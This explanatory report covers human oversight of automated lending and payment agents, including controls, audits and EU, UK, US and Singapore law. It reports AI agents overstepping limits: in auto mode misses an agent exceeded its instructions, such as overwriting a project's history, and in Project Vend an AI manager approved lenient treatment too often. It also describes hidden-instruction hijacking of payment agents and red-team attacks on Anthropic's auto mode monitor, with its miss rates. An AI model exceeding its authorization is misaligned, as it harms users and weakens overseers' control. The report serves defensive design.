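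This is the reverse of the luggage-screening result, in which people missed the rare items. Feedback may explain the difference, since the galaxy sorters never learned whether they were right, and people seem to miss rare items most when they do get feedback. If the galaxy result held for the lender, reviewers would reject more sound offers when most of the queue was sound. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix may be uneven, which takes little effort. Sorting galaxies is very different from reviewing loan files, but the result is a reason not to assume that d and f measured under one escalation rule will hold under another.

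### Where the truth comes out later

Turan limits the argument to subjective judgments with delayed outcomes. Where the truth eventually becomes clear, as in bank fraud, Turan says a firm should simply compare the person and the software against it and use the better predictor. Financial decisions fall on both sides of this line:

| Decision | What the firm learns later |
|---|---|
| Merging two customer records | The original documents or a phone call can settle it |
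| Sending a payment | Whether it reached the right person, often within days |
| Approving a loan | Whether the borrower repaid, after months or years |
| Rejecting a loan or blocking a payment | Usually nothing |
| Granting an exception to policy, or judging whether a loan suits a customer | Reasonable people may still disagree |

There is a correct answer to whether the electrician's file contains a stranger's salary, but the decision to lend to him after a bad year depends partly on how much risk the lender wants. Later events can't show that a cautious reviewer was right and a generous one wrong, because a single default doesn't prove that a loan was a mistake.

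Reviewers tire even when a case has an objective answer, so the limit on useful review applies to fraud as well. An objective answer does let a firm measure its reviewers' catch rate instead of assuming one. But even for fraud, the evidence arrives late and incomplete, which makes Turan's advice harder to follow than it sounds.

Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, calculates how much human review a firm needs just to gather the evidence for automating decisions. In this scheme, software scores each transaction, and people re-examine a random sample of those it would handle alone. The firm automates a range of scores only when completed audits show, with statistical confidence, that the error rate is below a chosen limit, and it sends everything else to a person. Deng proves that past audits can't guarantee today's error rate unless the firm assumes something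 about how fast fraud changes.

Audits use the same staff that automation is meant to free, so the best audit rate is again an intermediate one. On a set of online purchases, when 5% of transactions were audited, people reviewed 27.0% of all transactions in total, because too little evidence left too many cases in the manual queue. Auditing 10% lowered the total to 23.2%. At 30%, the audits themselves raised it to 37.6%.

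Deng then tested the scheme on three sets of past transactions, generously assuming that fraud patterns stayed stable. People reviewed 24.1% of online purchases, 46.0% of card transactions and 43.1% of cryptocurrency transfers. At 46%, the invented lender would have 920 reviews a day, nearly twice what its team can do at three minutes each. The software could handle most online purchases if the firm allowed 2% fraud among those approved automatically, but none if it allowed only 0.1%.

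Averages also hide the busy periods. In a typical hour, about 35% of card transaction cases went to people, but in at least one hour in twenty all of them did, because the evidence didn't yet support any automation. Deng's calculation counts reviews without considering how long they take or how tired reviewers get, so the percentages show how much review is needed based on the evidence, regardless of whether a firm has enough people to do it.

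*PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates what happens when a firm has too few analysts. Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, settles about 5.9 billion transfers a month, and none can be reversed. In 2025, its recovery process returned only about 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims. A bank may hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, the payment goes through if no analyst has reached it by then.

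Under one fixed rule, 52% of held payments went through without a review. Scheduling the same number of analyst hours to match when payments arrived cut this to 2%. With full staffing, a rule with fixed cut-offs did better than one that adjusted to the length of the queue, but the advantage disappeared when the team was half as large. A bank that sets its escalation rate based on a well-staffed weekday may therefore have the wrong rate for a holiday weekend.

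The simulator's data show which payments were fraudulent, including the blocked ones. A real bank doesn't know which of its blocked payments were fraudulent, so if it judges its rule only by completed payments, it will never notice how many honest customers it stopped.

The lender could estimate its own curve by randomly choosing whether its reviewers receive 500 or 1,000 offers each day and planting known errors among them. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, along with the age of the queue and the time spent on each request. The lender would need about 235 planted errors at each volume to distinguish reliably between catch rates of 67.5% and 55%. At ten a day, that would take roughly ten weeks.

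## What can protect or replace case-by-case approval?

Even at the best escalation rate in the earlier example, the invented lender sends out 1,500 offers a day that no person has seen, and its reviewers miss about a third of the harmful offers they do see. Other controls have to cover both gaps. They differ in what they stop, what they let through and how much of people's time they use:

| Control | Stops | Misses | Human attention |
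|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | Any action over the limit, at any volume | Wrong actions within the limit | Setting and updating limits |
| Plan or spending mandate approved in advance | Actions outside the approved task | Poor choices inside it | One decision per task |
| Delay before an action becomes final | Errors that a check finds in time | Errors that nothing checks for | Only when a check raises an alarm |
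| Review of a finished batch | Errors visible in the result | Harmful steps that leave no trace in the result | One review per batch |
| Automated reviewer | Most clearly dangerous actions | Ambiguous actions, and errors in data it doesn't see | Disputed or repeated blocks |
| Audit of a random sample | Nothing directly, but it reveals common errors | Rare errors | A fixed number of cases |

### Hard limits on amount, rate and recipient

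Software can enforce a limit on the ten-thousandth payment as strictly as on the first. Davidovic and Tourpe propose a design in which an agent may search, plan and suggest a payment, but a separate layer of fixed rules determines whether the payment goes ahead. The rules can limit the amount, the number of payments per hour or the recipients. A payment that breaks a rule fails or goes back to the agent for revision.

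In the earlier example, a faulty data field sent 50 loans of $10,000 to the wrong account in half an hour. A cap of $10,000 per payment wouldn't have stopped any of them. A limit of one loan per account per day would have stopped all but the first and kept the loss to $10,000. But if the field had slipped by one row, so that each loan went to the next borrower's account, the amounts, the pace and the number of payments per account would all have looked normal. To catch that error, the lender would need software that compares the account holder's name with the borrower's.

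Separate limits can also leave the total uncapped. If an agent may pay each supplier up to $10,000 and can add suppliers to the list, it can raise its own total budget without exceeding any limit. The payments company Dakota therefore requires a ceiling on total spending, or on the number of payments, before a customer can add a recipient to an agent's list. Citigroup's London desk had similarly capped orders in each company's shares but not the order as a whole.

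A firm also needs a way to stop everything when its limits turn out to be wrong. Davidovic and Tourpe favor graduated "kill switches", which might pause one type of payment before shutting down the whole system. They warn that a badly designed switch gives attackers a new target, since anyone who can trigger it can halt payments.

### One purchase under a spending mandate

A spending mandate is a set of limits that a customer approves for one task. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets authentication standards, is a public specification for such mandates. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample data for buying limited-edition gold sneakers while the shopper is away. The purchase works like this:

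1. The shopper tells her agent what she wants. The agent drafts mandates that allow one pair of a named model in her size, from one named merchant, for at most $200, within an hour.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model behind it, shows her these limits. She confirms them with a fingerprint, for example, and the software signs the mandates. They include her agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them. She can now leave.
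3. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a record of its contents and price.
4. The agent signs final mandates for exactly that cart, at $199. In the sample data in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, this happens 13 seconds after the shopper's approval.
5. The service that holds her card details checks the merchant and the amount against her limits, then releases a payment token for this purchase. The merchant checks the item, and its payment processor checks that the token matches the cart.
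6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires fixed code to perform these checks, even when an AI agent represents the merchant. A merchant that can't tell whether the cart meets the shopper's conditions can ask her to come back and approve it.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions, such as those on a web page, from taking over an agent. The protocol therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker and tries to limit the damage. In the sneaker example, a hijacked agent could do little more harm than overpaying slightly for the right shoes. If the shopper had approved any running shoes from any merchant, the agent could have spent her $200 on bad shoes from a dishonest one.

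An agent might try to use one mandate for two purchases at once. The AP2 specification forbids this but makes the agent's own software responsible for complying. The companies that process the payment are allowed, but not required, to reject the duplicate. The units are also confusing, because AP2 defines the limit on a single payment in cents, yet its example of that limit reads 100.50, which looks like dollars. A developer who confused the two could set a limit 100 times too high, much as Citigroup's trader confused dollars with index units.

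Mandates require little attention, and people may consider them more carefully than a stream of prompts, since Claude Code users reject whole plans far more often than single actions. But a mandate is dangerous if it is so broad that it approves almost anything. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, advises firms to tie each standing approval to a specific operation, make it revocable, and either exclude riskier operations or ask people to reconfirm them regularly.

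For the invented lender, the electrician's signed contract could serve as the mandate. It would let the payment agent send $10,000, once, to the account he confirmed. AP2 started with card payments and lists bank transfers as a later addition, so the lender would probably have to build its own version.

### Time to undo a mistake

A delay gives a firm a chance to withdraw an action before it does any harm. For an error that repeats, such as the out-of-date market rate in the earlier example, the number of wrong offers that reach customers is

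wrong offers sent = offers per minute × (minutes until someone notices − minutes of delay)

or zero if someone notices within the delay. In that example, software found the mistake after 30 minutes, when 100 wrong offers had gone out. Had the lender held each offer for half an hour, none would have. But if nobody noticed until an accountant looked 20 working days later, the same delay would have prevented only 100 of the 40,000 wrong offers. A delay is worth having only if some check runs during it.

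Corrections to records don't need a delay if the lender keeps the old version and a list of the decisions that relied on the new one. Without that list, the lender could split the electrician's merged record but wouldn't know that it had already used it to price a loan.

For payments, the delay has to come before the transfer, and the firm must choose what happens if no one reviews the payment in time. In the simulation of Brazil's Pix system, held payments went through if no analyst had reached them. AWS recommends a safe fallback, typically blocking the action, and a second person to contact when the first doesn't answer. But Davidovic and Tourpe note that a payment stuck in approval can increase liquidity risk, for instance when a company needs that money to make its own payments.

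### Reviewing a finished batch

Adobe's merchandising platform team updates the pricing and promotion pages on Adobe.com in more than 90 countries and 30 languages. According to Anthropic, the team built a loop in which agents build and verify the pages while auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, checks the agents' actions. Engineers then review finished sets of changes. The loop resembles an offer pipeline because customers see a wrong price on these pages as an offer. Anthropic doesn't report how many wrong prices the engineers catch, so the example shows only that a large company works this way.

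A reviewer can see problems in a batch that she couldn't see in a single item. If the invented lender's reviewer opened one offer at 9%, she might not notice anything wrong. If she saw a page showing that the morning's 300 offers averaged 9%, compared with 11% the day before, the stale market rate would be obvious.

The finished result doesn't show everything the agent did to produce it. A price page can be perfect even if the agent copied customer data to an outside service while making it, so batch review needs hard limits or an automated reviewer behind it. Batches can also grow too large for anyone to read. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck (2026, *Running auto mode in production*) that an agent had worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left him three sets of changes to review. If the lender's reviewer had ten minutes for a batch of 400 record merges, she would have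 1.5 seconds for each. An "approve all" button under that list would be little better than Citigroup's button for overriding 646 warnings. The lender could instead show her the totals and the 20 most unusual merges.

### How Anthropic's automated reviewer works

Auto mode checks actions in steps that take increasing time and computation. Fixed rules first allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, as well as edits inside the user's project, which the user can reverse. A language model then gives everything else a quick yes-or-no check, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model checks it again, this time reasoning through the case before deciding.

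Anthropic tested both checks in early 2026. The quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. Adding the slower check cut false alarms to 0.4%, but it also released some actions it should have stopped, which raised the miss rate to 17%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for the two checks together could be from about 8% to 30%.

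Suppose the same rates held for the invented lender's 2,000 offers a day, 20 of them harmful. The quick check alone would flag about 168 sound offers and miss one or two harmful ones. The slower check would block only about eight sound offers but miss three or four harmful ones. The lender could also have people review whatever the quick check flagged. To stop as many harmful offers as the slower check, these reviewers would need to catch 89% of the harmful offers flagged, well above the 75% assumed earlier for 200 careful reviews a day. Rates from coding may not hold for loans, but the lender could run the same comparison on its own data.

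In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, which didn't permit it to overwrite the project's history. A financial agent could make the same mistake by treating "pay this supplier" as permission to pay the supplier's new, unverified bank account.

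Auto mode sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or the documents it reads. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and hostile text in a document can't reach it directly. Human reviewers at the lender have no such protection from a persuasive memo. But this design suits a lender less well than a programmer, because many of the lender's errors are in the documents. An automated reviewer without access to the electrician's tax return couldn't detect the stranger's salary, but one that read the return might be influenced by text hidden there. AWS therefore advises firms to use fixed rules for the final judgment of a request's risk, and a language model's assessment only as an extra input.

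When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job, so false alarms cause little disruption. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person takes over, or the session ends if no one is available. This limit stops an agent from trying variations until one gets through. Anthropic has also added some blocks that auto mode should never lift, such as those on sending secrets outside the company. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with invented cases, Anthropic gave auto mode more information about the systems it protects, and the miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

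Some users follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves. At the payroll company Gusto, auto mode blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, but a cloud engineer there told Vorwerck that he turns it off on live systems and checks each action himself. At Nuro, engineers forbid the most dangerous commands and let auto mode judge the rest. Anthropic chose these customers for publicity, so their examples show how firms can combine controls, but not how well the combinations work.

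### An AI manager that said yes too often

Automated reviewers can also be too agreeable. In December 2025, Anthropic reported on the second phase of Project Vend, an experiment in which an AI agent ran a small shop. The agent had been giving discounts indiscriminately, so Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive and required that agent's approval for all financial decisions.

Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But the manager approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them, and it tripled the number of refunds. The approval rate of roughly 89% doesn't prove bad judgment, for the same reason that a 97% approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping. The increase in refunds is better evidence, because it suggests that some of the generosity had only moved to another category. A hard limit on the combined cost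 of discounts, refunds and gifts would have prevented this without depending on the manager's judgment.

### What a clean audit proves

An audit of randomly chosen cases shows a firm how often its automated decisions go wrong. If a share e of all decisions is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n audited cases is (1 − e)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean audit:

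highest plausible error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 300 clean cases, the lender could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its automated offers were wrong. That sounds reassuring, but 1% of 1,500 offers is 15 a day, and at $5,000 each they would cost $75,000. Much larger samples are needed to rule out rarer errors. The table assumes six minutes for a thorough audit of each case:

| Cases audited, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Chance that the sample would include an error that affects one case in 10,000 | Reviewers' time |
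|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3% | 30 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 26% | 300 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% | 3,000 hours |

If an error happens once in 10,000 cases and costs millions, a lender needs hard limits to keep the loss affordable, because audits alone can't provide enough protection.

The formula also assumes that auditors find every error in the cases they examine. If they find only half, a clean sample of 300 is consistent with an error rate of almost 2%. An auditor who reads only the credit memo would probably approve the electrician's loan again, so she needs the original documents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends comparing an agent's account of its work with the raw log of its actions.

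Repeated tests can make a sample look larger than it is. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 hidden-instruction attacks ten times each against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, and none succeeded. If all 720 attempts are treated as independent, the highest plausible success rate is about 0.4%. If ten runs of one attack provide only one piece of evidence, it is about 4%. The result also provides little evidence that auto mode stopped the attacks, since Anthropic reports an average success rate of 0.09% against the same models without it. The lender would be misled in a similar way if its 300 audited offers all came from one agent on one quiet morning, or from before its latest software update.

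### Keeping reviewers alert

People will still review the cases that other controls can't settle. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi collect ways to keep reviewers attentive, including planting errors for them to catch, rotating them between tasks, and having them record a view before seeing the agent's. The paper proposes these methods but doesn't test them, and the evidence for each is uneven.

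**Planted errors.** Airport software routinely inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener whether she caught them. This gives the airport a running catch rate, which it couldn't get from real weapons because they are so rare. Their rarity also makes it hard to show that the practice helps screeners find real weapons. Given the drawbacks of the laboratory method described earlier, the lender should plant errors mainly to measure its reviewers, vary the type of error, and make sure its software withdraws any planted offer that a reviewer approves.

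**Rotation.** Most of the evidence for rotation comes from long periods of monitoring rather than self-paced review, but rotation takes few resources. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest alternating between work with AI and the same work without it, which would also give the lender's reviewers practice.

One remedy for over-reliance is to have reviewers judge a file before seeing the AI's advice. Wang, Zhang and Lu's loan experiment gives this some indirect support, but the method takes too long to use on every file. Using it on 20 files a day, at five extra minutes each, would take 100 minutes, or about 7% of the team's time.

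**A second checker** adds less protection when it tends to miss the same things as the first. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the testers and auto mode both missed 110 of the 1,053 commands, slightly more than the 100 or so expected if their misses had been unrelated. Two people with the same training and the same screen would probably overlap more than a person and a program. All three approvers of the Revlon payment, for example, missed the same error. A second checker should at least work without seeing the first one's decision, and preferably from different information.

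Second checks also take up hours that reviewers could spend on first checks. In the earlier invented example, the riskiest 250 offers contain about 13 harmful ones, and reviewers miss about three and a half of them. A fully independent second check would catch two or three of those. Reviewing the next 250 offers instead would take the same time and catch about two harmful ones. The second check therefore catches slightly more, but only if the two reviewers are fully independent.

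### Measures that expose rubber-stamping

The catch rate on planted errors is the most direct measure, because a reviewer who approves without looking will miss nearly all of them. Measuring it precisely takes time. With ten planted errors a day, the lender's team would see about 200 in 20 working days. If the team caught 70% of them, its true catch rate would probably be within six percentage points of that figure. Each of the four reviewers would have seen only 50, so the margin for each would be about 13 points, too wide to rank them. The lender must also count how many sound offers the reviewers reject.

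Time per decision is available for every case, but an average can mislead. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of 20 files and 20 seconds on each of another 40 averages more than three and a half minutes, even though she has skimmed two-thirds of them. The lender should look at the share of very short reviews, such as the four-second one in the Bock case. It should also check whether complicated files take longer than simple ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider it a warning sign if complicated files don't take longer, or if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They also suggest tracking how often reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

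Any of these measures can become unreliable once it is a target. If the lender demanded three minutes per file, reviewers could leave a file open while they answered email. Planted errors are harder to game than review time, which is another reason to give them the most weight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which a firm could use for purposes other than improving review.

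### A combined design for the invented lender

The lender's four reviewers have 1,440 productive minutes a day. One sensible way to spend them, with invented case numbers, is this:

| Work | What happens without a person | What people do | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data corrections | Software makes clear-cut changes and keeps the old version | Check 40 doubtful merges | 120 |
| Standard offers | Offers within the limits go out after a 30-minute hold | Audit 15 chosen at random | 90 |
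| Unusual offers | Nothing goes out | Review 250, including ten planted errors | 750 |
| Payments | Software pays the contract amount once, to the confirmed account | Check 20 with a changed or mismatched account | 120 |
| Practice | – | Work through some applications without AI | 144 |

This adds up to 1,224 minutes, or 85% of the team's time, and the rest absorbs busy periods.

**Data corrections** come first because a person can still see the error at that stage. The lender's software could merge two records without approval only if the tax number and date of birth both match. If the second record in the electrician's case has no tax number, the proposed merge goes to a reviewer, who sees both records and their supporting documents and can phone the electrician if she isn't sure.

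**Standard offers** need no individual approval, but their amounts and interest rates must stay within fixed ranges. An automated reviewer checks each offer against the source documents. During the 30-minute hold, other software compares the average rate with the previous day's. Fifteen audits a day add up to 300 in 20 working days, which is enough to detect an error rate of a few percent but not a rare, disastrous error.

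**Unusual offers** include those for large loans, those based on conflicting figures, and those to applicants whose income has jumped since the previous year. If the bad merge went undetected, the electrician's sudden rise in income would probably put his file in this group. For the most doubtful files, the reviewer records her own estimate of the applicant's income before she opens the agent's memo.

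Payments depend mostly on hard limits because reviewers see little at that gate. If an account number has changed since the contract was signed, a reviewer phones the borrower at the number on the original application, because a thief who changed the account may also have changed the phone number. If nobody can reach the borrower, the payment is held.

The lender should reserve the second checker for changes to the limits, the pricing rule and the agents' instructions. These changes are few, and a mistake in one affects every later offer.

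This plan covers only 250 risky offers, half the number that gave the best result in the earlier example, where reviewers had no other duties. On those figures, reviewing 250 fewer offers would cost the lender more than $5,000 a day in missed errors. Three more reviewers, at $50 an hour, would cost about $900 a day and could handle the other 250 with time to spare. The lender should hire them rather than do as U.S. Bank did and raise its cut-off to suit the staff it has.

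## What does the law require of a human reviewer?

Under the plan just described, the invented lender would send out about 1,750 standard offers a day without anyone approving them. It could lawfully do so in the European Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and Singapore, though on different conditions. Few financial laws require a person to approve every loan, quote or payment. The table covers decisions that significantly affect an individual:

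| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must a person approve each case? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Binding | Yes, unless one of three exceptions applies |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | Binding on credit scoring and on life and health insurance pricing from December 2, 2027 | No, but someone must be able to oversee the system |
| UK: Articles 22A–22D of the UK GDPR | Binding since February 5, 2026 | No, except for some decisions that use sensitive data |
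| UK: privacy regulator's guidance | Draft of March 2026 | Explains what counts as human involvement |
| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Binding | No |
| US: bank supervisors' guidance on model risk | Not binding | No |
| Singapore: guidelines on AI risk management | Not binding; take effect from October 7, 2027 | No general rule; controls depend on the risk |

### When a credit score is itself the decision

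Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. A lender may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the customer explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, the customer can ask for a person to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. An insurer that uses health data can't rely on the contract exception alone.

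Clicking "approve" isn't enough to exempt a decision from Article 22. The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote in 2019, when the UK still applied the EU text, that a decision remains solely automated if a person has merely rubber-stamped it. According to Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO and the EU's data protection board advised that reviewers must check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it.

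The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), ruling that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions, but the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

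Without the ruling, the bureau could have said that it had decided nothing, and the bank could have said that it didn't know how the score was calculated. The same reasoning might apply to a software vendor whose agent writes credit memos, if underwriters nearly always follow the agent's recommendations. The court hasn't decided that question, but a lender that buys such an agent shouldn't assume that the law will treat the underwriter as the decision-maker just because the underwriter signed.

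In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the court added that a customer is entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used her data, and that a complex formula isn't enough. The case began when a phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed clarifying that a firm can rely on the GDPR's contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which simplified the AI Act the following July, didn't amend the GDPR.

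### The AI Act requires oversight, not approval

The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if they assess individuals' creditworthiness, or if they assess risk and set prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The high-risk category would include a system that assesses the electrician's creditworthiness, because the electrician is a self-employed individual, but not one that assesses a limited company applying for a loan.

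Article 14 requires the company that builds a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret and override its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

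Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require a person to approve each loan. It does require two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, so its drafters could have required approval for loans too. A lender could probably comply by having a person monitor the system, provided that person had the right tools and could step in before much harm was done.

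Under Article 14, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. The research described earlier suggests that awareness does little, since neither training nor instructions prevented the bias. A lender that relied on a warning in its staff manual might meet this part of the act without improving its catch rate.

These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the July regulation postponed them by 16 months. It also exempts systems already in use by December 2, 2027, unless their design changes significantly after that date. A lender could therefore keep an old scoring model outside the rules for years. That would be harder with an agentic pipeline, because replacing an agent's language model might count as a significant change.

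### What makes human involvement "meaningful" in the UK

The UK has replaced Article 22 with more permissive rules. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Firms may make such decisions if they tell customers about them and let customers comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to health and other sensitive data.

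The act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires firms to consider how far a decision rests on profiling, and ministers can specify what counts. The fullest account is in the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It says a reviewer should be able to change the outcome, have suitable training and consider the data behind the decision. The reviewer must do this for every decision before it takes effect, and the firm should record the reviewer's part in it.

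The draft has some surprising consequences for the invented lender's plan:

- The 15 random audits a day wouldn't make the other standard offers human decisions, because the ICO says spot checks aren't sufficient.
- Checking a doubtful merge probably wouldn't count as involvement in the loan decision. The ICO treats a decision as automated if a person only supplies the data, even though the record gate is where a reviewer can correct the electrician's income most easily.
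- A fixed rule that a person wrote, such as a ban on transfers above the contract amount, probably isn't an automated decision at all. The ICO's example is a shop's rule about which payment cards it accepts.
- Freezing a customer's account because a model suspects fraud can be a significant decision, so a control that protects the lender's money may trigger the customer's right to human intervention.

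The lender should keep its reviewers at the record gate, accept that many of its offers legally count as solely automated, and provide the safeguards. The draft may also change, since the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as under consultation and says it will inform a statutory code. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organizations apply meaningful involvement inconsistently.

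For payments, the customer's approval usually matters most in law. The UK has no specific rules for payments by agents, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, so existing rules apply. Some payments require the customer to prove her identity with two independent factors, such as a card and a PIN. The firm considers this impossible when an agent pays without her direct involvement. A payment provider that can't show she authorized the payment may have to refund it, and approval by one of its own employees wouldn't solve that problem. A mandate she signs in advance might solve it, but Davidovic and Tourpe list legal liability for agents' payments as an unresolved question.

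### Supervisors in the United States and Singapore

US federal law gives applicants no general right to have a person review an automated credit decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or notice of the right to request them. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, so a lender that can't explain its model isn't excused because a person approved the refusal.

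Bank supervisors address models mainly through guidance. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed. In April 2026, both agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance with a version that excludes generative and agentic AI. The new guidance may therefore cover a bank's pricing model but not an agent that reads tax returns. The bank remains responsible for running both safely.

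California will have a test much like the UK's from January 1, 2027. Its privacy regulations will count a person as involved in a decision only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyzes it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. But the state's privacy law exempts data covered by federal financial privacy law, probably including the data in most loan applications.

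The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, has said more about agents. Its guidelines of October 7, 2026 apply to all financial institutions and explicitly cover AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that boards and senior managers should decide how much AI risk the firm will accept and establish who is accountable. Firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management from October 2027 and those on controls over a system's life cycle by October 2028. Firms are also accountable for AI that outside companies supply, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). MAS guidelines aren't law, and ignoring them isn't an offense,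 but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when assessing its risk.

In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and a group of financial firms published a white paper on agents that act "at speeds beyond practical human oversight", according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). Rather than relying mainly on human approval for these agents, the paper proposes software checkpoints that compare each action with the agent's mandate and risk limits before it takes effect. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether firms need further guidance about agents.

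MAS is more worried about customers' own agents. Its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers in November not to give agents their login details, because the safeguards are inadequate (AsiaOne's *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026)). Singapore is developing a common protocol that would let banks verify an agent and the limits of its authority, according to CNA's *MAS warns against giving AI agents login details of financial accounts* (2026). International advice leaves more room for human approval. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports a call for firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person.

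### A reviewer with 43 seconds

Suppose the lender abandons its plan and requires a person to approve all 2,000 offers, at 43 seconds each. She accepts nearly every recommendation. European and UK regulators would have these questions about her:

| | GDPR, as regulators interpret it | EU AI Act | UK draft guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Can she change the decision? | Can she override the output or stop the system? | Does she have the discretion to alter the decision? |
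| Information | Does she consider all the relevant data? | Can she interpret the output and spot anomalies? | Does she take into account the data and factors behind it? |
| Time | Does she have any real influence, or does she routinely apply the recommendation? | Does she have the support she needs? | Does she assess every case before the decision takes effect? |
| Competence | Is she competent to change the decision? | Does she have the necessary skills and training? | Does she understand the system's logic, limits and risks? |

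None of these rules sets a minimum review time. The reviewer may well have the authority and training, but she can't compare a memo with a tax return in 43 seconds. Under the GDPR and the UK test, the lender would probably have to treat her approvals as solely automated decisions. Any record it kept of her involvement would then count against it, as the four-second record did against the law firm in the Bock case.

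The lender would use 24 staff hours a day on approvals with little legal value. It would do better to automate the standard offers openly, under the contract exception in the EU or with the required safeguards in the UK, and give its reviewers enough time for the unusual ones. The AI Act might not prevent either arrangement, as long as someone else could effectively oversee the system.

The reviewer's acceptance rate alone proves little, since even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly every offer. The finding in the SCHUFA case was more useful because it concerned only what happened after a poor score. The lender could similarly calculate how often reviewers overturn the software's recommendations to refuse an applicant. If they overturned three out of 300, the software would in effect be deciding who was refused, though this wouldn't show whether the refusals were wrong.

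US supervisors would probably focus more on the lender than on the reviewer. They could ask whether the lender's stated reasons for a refusal were the real ones, and whether anyone with influence had tested the model. The Monetary Authority of Singapore could ask which senior manager had accepted the risk of giving the reviewer 43 seconds.

### Can a reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee such algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. Requiring a reviewer therefore gives a false sense of security and lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm without fixing it. Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would first have to show that the algorithm was appropriate and that evidence supported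 the proposed form of oversight. The public would then have a say before the agency adopted the algorithm.

The law gives private firms an incentive to present nominal review as meaningful, which strengthens his argument. According to the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the right to human intervention applies only to solely automated decisions. If the lender could pass off its 43-second approvals as meaningful review, the electrician would lose his statutory right to have someone reconsider a refusal, and could end up with less protection than if no one had reviewed the decision at all.

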